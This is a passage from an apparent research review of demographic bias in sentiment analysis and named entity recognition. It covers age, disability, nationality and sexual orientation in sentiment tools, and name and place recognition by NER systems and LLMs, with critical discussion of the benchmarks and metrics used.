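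The 1.66 figure also doesn't apply equally to all the tools, because the regression has separate terms for different kinds of tool. Strictly, it describes tools that use word lists and whose developers did not validate them on social media. For otherwise similar tools that learn from labelled text, the estimate is 1.66 × 0.59, or 0.98, which is practically no difference. When Díaz and colleagues analysed the tools one at a time, only 4 of the 15 were significantly more likely to label the "young" sentences positive. The effect was large in some of these, and for EmoLex, a word list, the odds more than tripled.

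A second experiment used adjectives that only hint at age. The researchers took 500 common adjectives and used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, to find an "older" and a "younger" version of each. For "stubborn", one set of embeddings gave "obstinate" as the older version and "courageous" as the younger. Compared with a neutral substitute, the "older" adjectives were 0.91 times as likely to get a positive label, and the "younger" ones 1.09 times. This is better evidence of bias in the embeddings than in the sentiment tools, because a tool should score "courageous" more positively than "obstinate".

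In the third experiment, Díaz and colleagues looked for the source of the bias by training a simple classifier on the data behind one of the tools, more than a million tweets labeled by their emoticons. On 169 new pairs of sentences, the classifier's average probability of "positive" was 0.52 for "old" and 0.59 for "young". They then removed the 13,781 tweets that contained the age words and retrained the classifier. The gap shrank from 0.067 to 0.006, and only two sentences still changed label.

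This confirms that the bias came from a small part of the training data. The remedy works well for a classifier that only counts words, because such a classifier can't learn anything about a word missing from its training data. The remedy would be much harder to apply to a modern language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text containing "old" and "young" before it is trained on sentiment.

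Research on LLMs often concerns the text they write, which is a separate question from what sentiment they assign to other people's text. A hotel that uses an LLM to sort reviews needs to know how the model classifies them, and if the model also replies to guests, the hotel needs to know the tone of the replies too. A model could write warmly to old people and still misjudge the sentiment of their complaints.

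*Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) studies persuasive messages that LLMs wrote for different age groups. Adjectives such as "fresh" and "dynamic" were the most typical of messages for young adults, while "dependable" and "traditional" were among the least typical. All four words are favourable, so messages for different age groups could get the same sentiment score even though they rely on stereotypes.

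### Disability

The thirteen disability groups in the 2021 study came from *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (2020), by Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues at Google. They collected 56 phrases for people with and without disabilities, and used guidelines from three US organisations to separate recommended phrases, such as "a person with dyslexia", from others, such as "a slow learner". They then took 1,000 sentences from Reddit, replaced a "he" or "she" with each phrase, and measured how much this changed the score from Google's sentiment model, on a scale from −1 to 1.

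| Group | Change with recommended phrases | Change with other phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Down's syndrome | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| Mobility | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| Chronic illness | −0.09 | −0.27 |
| Mental health | −0.03 | −0.15 |
| Hearing | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| Sight | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Without a disability | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| All phrases | −0.04 | −0.06 |

The last two rows make the overall result hard to interpret. "A person without a disability" lowered the score by 0.05, slightly more than the average recommended phrase. The average drop may therefore have little to do with attitudes to disabled people, and could come from replacing a short pronoun with a long phrase or from the word "disability" itself. The differences between groups are better evidence, because most of the phrases have a similar form. "A person with Down's syndrome" lowered the score far more than phrases about deaf or blind people.

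For Down's syndrome and mobility, the recommended phrases lowered the sentiment score more than the offensive or outdated ones. For chronic illness, "an invalid" lowered the score most. Many people would find this old-fashioned term insulting, so a negative score is partly justified.

Hutchinson and colleagues also looked for a cause in a public collection of online comments. Of the 4,889 comments that mentioned mental illness, 21% were labeled toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Words related to homelessness, guns and drugs were unusually common in the comments that mentioned mental illness, even after the researchers balanced the numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments. A model trained on such text could associate mental illness with these subjects.

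Venkit and colleagues built a dedicated test, the Bias Identification Test in Sentiment (BITS). The first version, which Narayanan Venkit and Wilson (2021), in *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis*, described, had 1,126 sentences. The 2023 version has 1,920 sentences from ten templates, such as "I have a ___ friend", and 420 of them mention no group. The researchers used two lists of disability terms:

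- The clinical list has names of conditions, such as "depression", "hearing loss" and "attention deficit disorder".
- The everyday list has words common on social media, such as "autistic", "deaf" and "blind".

For comparison, they also inserted terms for people without a disability, such as "neurotypical", and common adjectives, such as "new" and "big". The table gives the average change in score from the version that mentions no group.

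| Tool | Clinical terms | Everyday terms | Without a disability | Common adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | −0.25 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| TextBlob | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Google Cloud | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| DistilBERT | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.05 |

Venkit and colleagues conclude that all four tools are biased against disabled people. The evidence is strong for VADER and TextBlob, and reasonable for DistilBERT, a small neural network. It is weak for Google Cloud, whose score fell more for ordinary adjectives than for disability terms.

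VADER showed bias mainly on the clinical terms, probably because it adds up ratings for individual words, and "depression", "loss" and "disorder" are negative in most other contexts. TextBlob had no overall reaction to the clinical terms but scored the everyday ones much lower. Testing with only one list would therefore have missed most or all of the bias in one of the tools.

Venkit and colleagues also inserted the same terms into real posts about disability from Reddit and Twitter. For VADER, the gap between the clinical terms and the terms for people without a disability was 0.29 in the posts and 0.26 in the templates. For DistilBERT, it was 0.32 in the posts but only 0.07 in the templates. This makes sense if VADER applies roughly the same penalty wherever a word appears, while the effect of a word on a neural network's score depends on the rest of the sentence. Template results may therefore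 be a poor guide to the size of a neural network's bias in real text.

Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) measured the tone of LLM-written answers in *AccessEval*, a newer benchmark. They gave 21 LLMs 234 ordinary questions and nine versions of each that mentioned a disability. For example, one question asked how parents can support their children's education at home, and one of its variants asked about children with vision impairments. Depending on the model, 50% to 62% of the answers to the disability questions scored at least 5% lower on VADER than the answer to the corresponding ordinary question.

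These percentages are less bad than they sound, because the benchmark counts answers whose score fell but not those whose score rose. If rises and falls were equally common, up to half of the answers could still count as worse, so only the excess over 50% suggests a more negative tone. The use of VADER is also a problem because it penalises clinical terms, as the BITS results show. An answer about hearing loss, for example, will almost always contain the word "loss". Some of the bias that Panda and colleagues attribute to the LLMs may therefore come from VADER.

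### Nationality

Researchers found in 2021 that nationality was the least affected attribute, but that result depends on their choice to compare countries grouped by GDP, mostly in sentences about places and companies.

Results differ on real text. Barriere and Cifuentes swapped names from different countries in tweets and found a bias related to the language spoken in the country in every classifier they studied, including those for sentiment. Their results also suggest that a model's pretraining data matter more for English-speaking countries. If classifiers favour countries for their language and not their wealth, grouping countries by GDP would mix favoured and unfavoured countries and make the differences between groups look smaller.

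The nationality test of Czarnowska and colleagues could not have detected a bias against names from particular countries, because it changed only the country and never a person's name. *BiasFinder* describes a way to build a test for this bias from existing texts. It first links the words that refer to the same person, then uses NER to find the person's name among them, and infers the person's gender from the linked words, such as "she". It replaces the name only with names of the same gender, so that changing the country doesn't also change the gender. The test can only include names that the NER system recognises, so if the system misses more names from some countries, the test will cover those countries less well.

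Tanaka, Sasano and Takeda (2024), in *Are Social Sentiments Inherent in LLMs?*, asked five LLMs questions about nationalities, such as whether Thai people like Chinese people. They scored the answers with VADER and compared the results with an opinion poll. The correlation ranged from 0.27 to 0.65, depending on the model and the type of question, and was highest for GPT-4.

A high correlation means that the model describes public opinion fairly accurately, which isn't a fault in itself but becomes one if the same information affects how the model classifies text. An LLM may have learned that one nation is unpopular in another, but it should still classify a positive review as positive when the review mentions either nation. Tanaka and colleagues did not test for this effect on classification.

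In *From Anger to Joy*, Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025) told LLMs to take on the identity of a person from a particular country and examined which emotions the models attributed to that person. The models attributed shame, fear and joy unevenly across regions, and their answers often differed from those of real people, especially for negative emotions. This is good evidence that the models stereotype how people from different countries feel, but it doesn't show whether an LLM would misread a text that one of those people wrote.

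### Sexual orientation

In the 2021 study, both models treated the five sexual orientation groups differently. In the three-class model, the ranking of these groups was more consistent across templates than the ranking for disability, age or nationality. The significance tests don't show which groups scored lower, and the published results for individual groups cover only gender.

Kardkovács and colleagues compared "straight", "gay", "lesbian" and "bisexual" in sentences written by ChatGPT. On average, the 14 sentiment models they tested failed 17.2% of the test cases by treating the groups differently. The best model failed 5.9% and the worst 44.8%. The average is only a rough guide to ordinary sentiment tools, because three of the models were built for financial text and three others detect emotions, which gives them more labels to switch between.

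The sentences may also exaggerate the problem. In one, a volleyball coach admires a "lesbian" player for her tomboy style, and the other version replaces "lesbian" with "straight". Kardkovács and colleagues point out that few people would mention the player's orientation. If "straight" is rarely used this way in a model's training data, the model's prediction may change because of the odd wording rather than the group.

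*Queer People are People First* (2023) compared LLM-written descriptions of successful people whose sexual orientation was either stated or left out. It used a "regard" score, which measures how favourably a text portrays someone. Stating that the person was straight changed the average score by 0.01 for men and −0.05 for women, while stating that they were gay or lesbian changed it by 0.31 for men and 0.27 for women.

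The content also changed. In one example, the model described a lesbian businesswoman mainly through her charity work and support for inclusion, and wrote little about her business skills. A sentiment score alone could miss this because praise for charity work is also positive.

### Large language models as sentiment classifiers

Kardkovács and colleagues also ran their test on three small LLMs and described these runs as preliminary. The models were Microsoft's Phi-3 mini, Mistral 7B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its larger R1. The table gives the percentage of test cases each model failed.

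| Attribute | Number of groups | 14 sentiment models (average) | Phi-3 mini | Mistral 7B | DeepSeek-R1 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 3 | 11.0% | 10.2% | 4.4% | 5.8% |
| Disability | 4 | 20.5% | 2.8% | 5.6% | 10.4% |
| Nationality | 5 | 14.4% | 11.6% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| Sexual orientation | 4 | 17.2% | 19.2% | 21.8% | 9.6% |

The older sentiment models did worst on disability, as in the 2021 study. Disability was Phi-3 mini's best attribute of the four, and Mistral 7B did almost as well on it as on age. But both LLMs still had trouble with disability on a second test set, CrowS-Pairs, an older collection of sentences that crowd workers wrote about stereotypes. Phi-3 mini failed 23.3% of the disability cases and Mistral 7B failed 26.6%. Disability was Phi-3 mini's worst attribute on this set.

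All three LLMs in the table did worse on nationality than on age. The choice of groups may explain this, because the test compared Americans, Ukrainians, Russians, Israelis and Palestinians. Four of these groups were involved in wars at the time, and news about them contains many negative words. A model also has more chances to fail with five nationalities than with three age groups.

Some of the age failures come from strange sentences. One describes a teenage couple drinking tea on a porch as "a scene reminiscent of a bygone era", which makes more sense in the original version about an elderly couple. Another describes a teenager who keeps up the traditional routines of a lifetime "despite his age".

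A low failure rate also doesn't prove a model is good at sentiment analysis. The test checks whether the answers for different groups match, not whether they are right. A model that labels every sentence neutral would never fail. This matters most for the smallest model, which failed less than 5% of the CrowS-Pairs cases for every attribute.

These figures are the most direct evidence in this report on how LLMs classify sentiment across the four attributes, but they don't include any large commercial model. The much more capable LLMs of 2026 could be less sensitive to identity terms, or sensitive to different ones, and tests of small models from 2024 and 2025 can't show whether they are.

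*Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) uses LLMs to judge the sentiment of a sentence towards a named politician. Names can also indicate nationality and gender. Russian names were overrepresented in one political group and women in another, so a difference between political groups could partly reflect these attributes. A test for nationality bias using the same method would need to balance political affiliation across countries.

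Two 2026 studies come closer to the question, although their task is hate speech rather than sentiment analysis. *Rating the Raters* (2026) estimated how strictly each LLM rates the hatefulness of comments, and whether that strictness depends on the group a comment targets. It found a significant adjustment in strictness in 82 of 126 combinations of model and group. Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 were the most sensitive to the target group.

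*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested LLMs on 421 templates that were identical for seven groups. Without this control, the models seemed to wrongly label harmless sentences as hateful more often for some groups than for others. Most of that difference came from reclaimed slurs (insults that members of a group now use for themselves), which appeared in the test only for some groups, and it disappeared when the templates were identical. The models still gave different criteria for their decisions when only the group changed, so equal error rates did not mean that they judged every group by the same standard.

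Sentiment tests have the same weakness when the list of terms for one group contains insults and the list for another does not. Hutchinson and colleagues avoided this for disability by reporting results for recommended phrases separately from those for other phrases, but the 2021 study averaged over all the terms for a group, including offensive ones.

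## Named entity recognition: how bias is measured and what has been found

Bias tests for NER compare how often a system finds names associated with different groups. The tester must first decide what counts as finding a name with several words.

### Scoring a name of several words

For metrics that use labels, such as F1 and the false negative rate (FNR), Czarnowska and colleagues count only exact matches as correct. Suppose a system labels "New Zealand" in "The festival in New Zealand was wonderful" as O and U-LOC instead of B-LOC and L-LOC. It has missed New Zealand and reported a place called "Zealand", so this one error counts as both a false negative and a false discovery. Other studies use partial matching, which accepts any overlap with the correct name, so "Zealand" would count as a match.

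Exact matching puts multi-word names at a disadvantage. If a system labels each word correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get "Chad" right 95% of the time, "New Zealand" 90% and "Papua New Guinea" 86%. A group of countries with many multi-word names would have a higher FNR even if the system handled every word equally well.

For metrics that use probabilities, the tester adds up the probabilities of all the labels that belong to the same class. These numbers are invented, and I-LOC is the label for a middle word in a name of three or more words:

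| Word | B-LOC | I-LOC | L-LOC | U-LOC | Total for location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Zealand | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

The rest of the probability goes to O and to other classes, such as organization. Counterfactual metrics need comparable scores for names of different lengths, so the tester averages the scores of the words in each name, which gives 0.75 for New Zealand. If "Chad" also scores 0.75 in the same sentence, the metric shows no difference between the two countries.

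Adding up the label probabilities hides mistakes about where a name begins and ends. If the system gives U-LOC a probability of 0.90 for both words, the location score is a high 0.90. But those labels mark "New" and "Zealand" as two separate places, so exact matching counts the country as missed. Averaging the two words' scores can also hide a mistake. Scores of 0.30 for "New" and 0.98 for "Zealand" average 0.64, although the system would probably leave "New" out of the name.

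The 2021 model's labels and probabilities can also disagree because they come from different parts of it. A final component, called a conditional random field, chooses the labels for the whole sentence together, but Czarnowska and colleagues took the probabilities from the part before it. A word's most probable label was therefore not always its final label.

Probability metrics that average over every word in a sentence dilute the differences between countries. If one country's name scores 0.16 lower than another's in an eight-word sentence, and the other seven words score the same, the average difference is 0.02. Versions restricted to true location words avoid this problem. The researchers left out metrics based on the false positive rate because their simple test sentences offered few opportunities for false positives.

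### Countries grouped by GDP

The 2021 study tested NER only for nationality. The researchers trained the model on the CoNLL-2003 news data, and its F1 was 0.94 on the competition's development set. They then tested it on the 22 templates described earlier, with the countries divided into six groups by GDP.

Despite the high F1, Czarnowska and colleagues found a big gap in performance between the richest countries and those with lower GDP. The positive average equality gap, which is signed, shows that the model gave the two richest groups of countries a lower probability of being places than it gave the others. This is unexpected, because rich countries appear often in English-language news, and the poorer ones include Chad and Jordan, which are also first names.

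The researchers don't explain this result, but the length of the names may be one reason. "United States", "United Kingdom" and "New Zealand" all begin with an ordinary English word, and a low score for that word would lower the average for the name. But "Sierra Leone" and "Burkina Faso" are also two words long, so this is only a guess. Repeating the test with one-word names would help check it.

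A few difficult names could also account for much of the gap. Each group has about 32 of the roughly 190 countries, so a country that the model misses in every template would add three percentage points to its group's FNR. Results for individual countries would show whether the model does worse on rich countries in general or only on a handful of names.

### Place names in humanitarian reports

Country names are among the easiest place names to recognise. Aid organisations also need to find towns, districts and refugee camps, and they could overlook a crisis if their tool misses those names.

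Belliardo, Kalimeri and Mejova (2023), in *Leave no Place Behind*, asked specialists to mark the places in 469 English-language documents from the humanitarian sector. They distinguished literal place names, which refer to a location, from associative ones, which refer to something connected with a location. "Syria" is literal in "central Syria" but associative in "Syria Red Cross". Only literal names count as correct answers, because an organization's name doesn't show where it is working.

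The name-matching method had a large effect on the scores. An existing version of RoBERTa had an F1 of 0.72 with exact matching and 0.85 with partial matching. Fine-tuning (further training) on the specialists' labels raised these scores to 0.79 and 0.93.

Belliardo and colleagues then ran the original and fine-tuned models on 6,733 documents and linked the names to a geographical database. The fine-tuned RoBERTa found 55% fewer places in the United States, but 14% more in Sudan and 102% more in Morocco. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may have reduced a bias towards Western countries. However, these documents had no correct labels. The fine-tuned model had also learned to ignore associative names, so it may have stopped marking phrases such as "US Government".

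Cafferata, Demarco and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response*, used 467 of the same documents and compared error rates between continents. They corrected the earlier labels, which left about 8,000 literal place names. The table gives the share of true places each system missed under partial matching.

| System | Asia | Africa | Americas | Europe |
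|---|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy, medium model | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| spaCy, transformer model | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| spaCy, transformer model, fine-tuned | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| RoBERTa | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The medium model from spaCy, a free software library, missed more than a quarter of the places in Asia but only 6% of those in Europe. It also did much better on high-income countries than on poorer ones. The 2021 study found the reverse. The two studies used different models, texts and kinds of place, so neither shows that NER in general favours rich or poor countries.

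GPT-5 missed very few places on any continent, and its FNR varied by only 0.01 across continents. This result depends partly on counting partial matches. With exact matching, GPT-5 missed 17% of all places instead of 1%. Systems often mark only part of a long place name, such as "Rosario" in "Rosario in Santa Fe province", which is usually enough for an aid worker who will read the passage anyway.

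Fine-tuning helped RoBERTa on three continents but hurt it in Europe. Its highest miss rate moved from Asia (0.67) to Europe (0.73), and the gap between continents grew from 0.17 to 0.29. The spaCy transformer model's miss rate in Europe also went from the lowest of any continent to the highest. Its gap was 0.06 before and after fine-tuning, so a tester who looked only at the gap would have seen no change. A likely reason for the shift toward Europe is that the training documents contained few literal European places, and the models learned that a European name was usually not a correct answer.

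The prompt can also change the gap. GPT-4o's gap was 0.27 with no examples in the prompt. With an example, the gap was 0.05 when the model listed the places and 0.02 when it copied the text and marked the places in it. Any bias score for an LLM therefore applies to the model and the prompt together.

The labels partly depend on the systems being tested, because annotators improved them by reviewing disagreements with GPT-4o and then with the spaCy transformer model. If the original annotators and both systems overlooked a village, it stayed unlabelled, and missing it did not count as an error for any system. The measured miss rates may therefore be too low, especially for places that are hard to recognise.

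### Why Europe has so many false discoveries

GPT-5's false discovery rate (FDR) follows a very different pattern from its FNR. In Europe, 73% of the places it marked were wrong, compared with 17% in Africa, a gap of 0.56. Every system in the study's main comparison had an FDR gap of at least 0.43.

Cafferata and colleagues note that fewer than 2% of the true places were in Europe, or at most about 160. The counts in the first two columns below are invented, but they match GPT-5's published error rates. The third column has the same number of false places in Europe but more true ones.

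| | Europe | Africa | Europe with more true places |
|---|---|---|---|
| True places | 150 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| True places found | 147 | 3,960 | 3,920 |
| False places | 397 | 811 | 397 |
| FNR | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| FDR | 73% | 17% | 9% |

In this example, GPT-5 marks twice as many false places in Africa as in Europe, but they make up a smaller share of its African results because it also finds thousands of true places there. If it had found 4,000 true places in Europe and the same 397 false ones, its FDR there would be 9%. The gap of 0.56 therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 is worse at recognizing European names.

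The high FDR still matters in practice, because a map based on the first column would show 544 places in Europe instead of 150, and most of them would be wrong. GPT-5's FDR is also high for high-income countries, at 0.50 compared with 0.17 to 0.23 for the other income groups. Many of the false places may come from mentions of donor governments and international organizations, which are often based in rich countries.

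To find out whether the system treats the names differently, a tester could divide the number of false places by the number of associative names, since each associative name is a chance to make this mistake. If the documents contained 1,000 associative names for Europe and 2,000 for Africa, the error rates would be about 40% and 41%. The system would then be treating the two groups almost equally, despite the large gap in FDR.

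The FNR for European places is also less certain because there are only 150 true European places. One or two more misses would change the rate by about a percentage point, which is the entire gap between continents for GPT-5.

### Women's and men's names

In *Man is to Person as Woman is to Location*, Mehrabi, Gowda and colleagues (2019) tested how well NER systems recognise first names. They inserted 139 years of US baby names into nine templates, such as "Charlotte is a person", and ran five models from the software packages Flair, CoreNLP and spaCy. A model could fail by giving the name the wrong class or no label at all.

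They calculated the error rates in two ways:

- The unweighted rate is the share of different names that the model gets wrong.
- The weighted rate is the share of babies whose names the model gets wrong.

Suppose a model recognises 99 of 100 girls' names but misses "Charlotte", and 5% of the girls are called Charlotte. The unweighted error rate is 1% and the weighted rate is 5%. The weighted rate better reflects how many people the errors affect.

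For the template "is a person", the weighted error rates were higher for female names in all five models. The unweighted rates were also higher, with four marginal exceptions. The most common girls' names from 2018 that Flair got wrong were Charlotte, Sofia, Victoria, Madison and Aurora, and it labelled all five as places. That year, 39,471 babies received these names, compared with 20,930 who received the five most common boys' names that Flair got wrong.

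Many of these girls' names are also place names, so naming customs may explain part of the difference. But in the sentence "Charlotte is a person", the name clearly refers to a person. The training data may also have contributed, since female names made up 62% of the distinct names in the baby records but only 42% of those in the CoNLL-2003 training set.

Software updates did not always help. When spaCy's medium model went from version 2.0 to 2.1, its error rate rose about twice as much for female names as for male ones. A newer version of CoreNLP labelled more names but often chose the wrong class. For example, it labelled "June" as a date, while the older version gave it no label. Mehrabi and colleagues found no overall improvement because their test counts both missing and wrong labels as errors. However, the new version would be safer for a redaction tool that masks dates as well as names.

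### Names and ethnicity

Mishra, He and Belli (2020), in *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, compared 123 first names typical of Black, Hispanic, Muslim and White men and women. They put three names into each template, as in "Alya told Jasmine that Andrew could pay with cash". The table shows the share of names recognised by each of three versions of the same model, which differed only in their word embeddings.

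| Group | GloVe | ConceptNet | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Black men | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Hispanic women | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Hispanic men | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Muslim women | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Muslim men | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| White women | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| White men | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Highest minus lowest | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

ConceptNet's developers had already adjusted its embeddings to reduce gender and ethnic bias, but the version of the model that uses them has the largest gap of the three in how well it recognises different groups' names.

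Mishra and colleagues conclude that the ELMo version is the least biased. ELMo represents words by their letters, which helps with names that were not in the training data. But its smaller gap comes mostly from doing worse on the names that GloVe handles best. It recognised fewer names than the GloVe version in six of the eight groups, and the only clear improvement was for Hispanic men. A user who wants to find as many names as possible in every group might reasonably prefer GloVe.

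They attribute part of the bias to the CoNLL-2003 training data, which contain the White men's names 148 times and the Black women's names not at all. These counts don't explain the results very well. The GloVe version recognised 97% of the White women's names, which appear only 17 times, but 79% of the Hispanic men's names, which appear 89 times. Some of the Hispanic men's names have other meanings, and "Santiago", which is also a city, was among the hardest even for ELMo. With only 15 names in most groups, one name that a model never recognises lowers the group's result by almost seven points.

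The researchers also inserted the names into 289 real news sentences. The gap fell to 0.12 with GloVe and 0.13 with ConceptNet, so the templates may have inflated it for these models. But for the large spaCy model, the gap grew from 0.17 to 0.22.

### Names in clinical records

Xiao and colleagues used 100 much longer templates, based on hospital discharge records and averaging nearly 13,000 characters. They inserted first and last names from 16 sets and tested nine tools, including general NER software and commercial redaction services.

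To separate the effect of race from that of popularity, Xiao and colleagues compared the races using only names of medium popularity, and measured the effect of popularity within the White group. All the most popular US names belonged to the White group, so comparing typical White names with typical Asian ones would also have compared common names with rarer ones.

Most tools had significant gaps on most of the attributes. On average, they recognised rare White names better than more popular Asian names, which is strong evidence that rarity alone doesn't explain the racial gap. They also did worse on names with another meaning in English, whatever race the names suggested, and most did worse when a name's usual gender conflicted with the rest of the text.

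A tool could have a low bias score and still miss many names. SpaCy scored 0.013 on the study's bias measure for race, where lower is better, and Amazon's service scored 0.022. But spaCy missed 37% of the names, while Amazon's service missed less than 8%. A hospital that chose spaCy for its lower bias score would expose far more patients than one that chose Amazon's service. Flair did better than both, with a race score of 0.006 and a miss rate of 2.6%.

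Even a 2.6% miss rate is high for redaction, because a record can contain many names. The test records had about seven mentions each. If misses were independent, Flair would leave at least one name in about 17% of the records. The true share could be lower, since a tool may miss the same name several times in one record.

Walia and colleagues measured this failure in police reports. Microsoft's Presidio left at least one name in 71.3% of the reports, and GABRIEL, an OpenAI tool they ran with GPT-5.4, did so in 22.8%. Counting whole documents also widens the gap between groups. If a tool misses 0.1% of one group's names and 0.4% of another's, and each report contains 50 independent mentions from a single group, about 5% of the first group's reports and 18% of the second's would still contain a name.

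Xiao and colleagues reduced the gaps for race and popularity by fine-tuning two of the tools on clinical text with a diverse set of names. Fine-tuning had a less even effect on the humanitarian documents, probably because the training data had so little coverage of Europe. Fine-tuning can reduce bias, but the new data have to include enough examples of each group.

### Names that resemble other words

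Pham and colleagues tested 12 LLMs on more than 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organization, medical syndrome, bacterium or mineral. For example, the surname "Adomite" resembles the mineral adamite. They inserted each name into five short texts that could describe either a person or a thing. For comparison, they tested 200 common US first names.

GPT-5 recognised 97% of the common names but only 72% of the ambiguous ones. The table gives the recall for each type of name.

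| What the name resembles | Number of names | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 2,061 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Organization | 3,605 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Syndrome | 5,245 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Bacterium | 677 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Mineral | 589 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Weighted average | | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Plain average of the five types | | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

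Llama 3.1 8B narrowly beats GPT-5-mini on the weighted average, which counts every name equally. It leads by 11 points on names that resemble organizations, which amounts to about 400 names, and trails by 31 points on names that resemble bacteria, which amounts to only about 210 because the group is small. GPT-5-mini leads on the plain average because that gives each type of name the same weight. Pham and colleagues use this average when they call GPT-5-mini the best LLM in the test.

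Neither average shows how many people a tool would expose in practice, because the number of names of each type depends on the lists of companies, diseases and minerals that the researchers started with. A hospital would need to weight the results by how common each type of name is among its own patients.

Llama also recognised 86.5% of the common names, so it had almost no gap between common and ambiguous names. A metric that measures only this gap would rate Llama as fairer than GPT-5-mini, which recognised 99.6% of the common names. Llama's FDR was 4.5%, compared with 0.04% for GPT-5-mini. Flair, which is not an LLM, recognised 83% of the ambiguous names with an FDR of zero, so it did better than GPT-5 on this test.

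Human readers also found the task difficult. In a survey, 204 volunteers classified 66% of the ambiguous names as people, but only 33% of those that resembled minerals. They also classified 40% of the names of real places, organizations and other non-human entities as people. The survey concentrated on names that LLMs often get wrong, so its results aren't directly comparable with the models' recall. But they suggest that the short texts often don't give enough information to tell whether a name refers to a person.

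Pham and colleagues reply that a privacy tool should be ready for the worst case, and that people would notice an unfamiliar name even if they misclassified it. This is a good argument for using the benchmark to find weaknesses in redaction tools, but the benchmark is a poor basis for estimating how often such tools fail on ordinary documents, which usually give more clues about whether a name refers to a person.

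The benchmark also groups names by spelling rather than by the ethnicity or nationality of the people who have them. It shows that people with certain unusual names get less protection, but not whether they come mainly from particular protected groups.

Some of the weakness is easy to reduce. Adding a warning about unusual names and one example to the prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall from 0.78 to 0.95, although the example closely resembled the test. The newer Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash reached a recall of 0.92 to 0.93 without these additions, with an FDR of 0.0%. They still missed about 7% of the ambiguous names but almost none of the common ones.

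## Why the same attribute gives different results in the two tasks

Czarnowska and colleagues found in 2021 that nationality was the least affected of the seven attributes in sentiment analysis, yet the NER model's results differed greatly between groups of countries. They don't explain the contrast. Four things could explain it: a country's name plays a different part in each task, the errors can have different sources, the models learned from different kinds of text, and the test sentences may have been easier in one task than in the other. Some evidence supports each explanation, but nobody has tested whether any of them accounts for the contrast.

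### Background in one task, the answer in the other

A sentiment model can ignore a country's name and still give the right label, but an NER model can't, because it has to label the name.

In principle, an NER model could work out what type of entity a name refers to from the rest of the sentence. In "The flight to X leaves in two hours", X has to be a place. In *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*, Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured how much models rely on such clues. They trained three versions of BERT, the Google language model on which RoBERTa is based, on the CoNLL-2003 news data. The table gives the F1 of each version on news and on Wikipedia articles.

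| What the model could use | News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| The word and its context | 0.925 | 0.752 |
| The word only | 0.803 | 0.580 |
| The context only | 0.516 | 0.522 |

On news, the word alone gave most of the full score, partly because the context often isn't enough to identify the type. When people were shown sentences that a context-only model had got wrong, with the name hidden, they usually couldn't work out the right type either.

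These results show that NER models depend heavily on the name itself, so a weakness in how a model represents a country's name should affect NER more directly than sentiment analysis. This may have caused the 2021 gap, but that is a guess, because nobody has run the word-only and context-only versions on the country templates.

### Learned associations and difficult names

A sentiment model can make biased errors because it has learned to connect a group with something bad, as when online comments link mental illness with guns and drugs. How developers select training data can contribute. *Queer People are People First* points out that the filters behind C4, a large collection of web text, remove documents more often if they contain words such as "gay" or "lesbian". The remaining documents then have more influence on what a model learns about those words.

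A negative association doesn't necessarily make a name hard to recognize. A model can associate Syria with war and still label "Syria" as a place. NER is more likely to fail if a name is rare, if the model splits it into odd pieces, or if it has another meaning.

Language models process text as tokens, and rare words are more likely than common ones to be split into several tokens. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, found that BERT has a single token for 134 of 159 one-word country names but splits "Andorra" into "And" and "orra". A name's frequency in the training data explained 38% of the variation in the number of tokens. When they hid country names in Wikipedia sentences, BERT filled in the right one 42% of the time for frequently mentioned countries and 26% for rarely mentioned ones.

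Frequency also correlated with GDP (0.82). *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) found similar correlations with GDP in two large sets of English image captions (0.84 and 0.81), but only a weak one with GDP per person (about 0.27). Frequency was therefore more closely related to the size of a country's economy than to the wealth of its people. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) also found that countries with a larger share of GDP appear more often in five collections of images and text.

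The 2021 model gave the two richest groups of countries a lower probability of being places. Rarity can't explain that result, because if it were the main problem, NER models should do worse on countries with a low GDP. Rarity could still help to explain why other systems miss more places in Africa and Asia.

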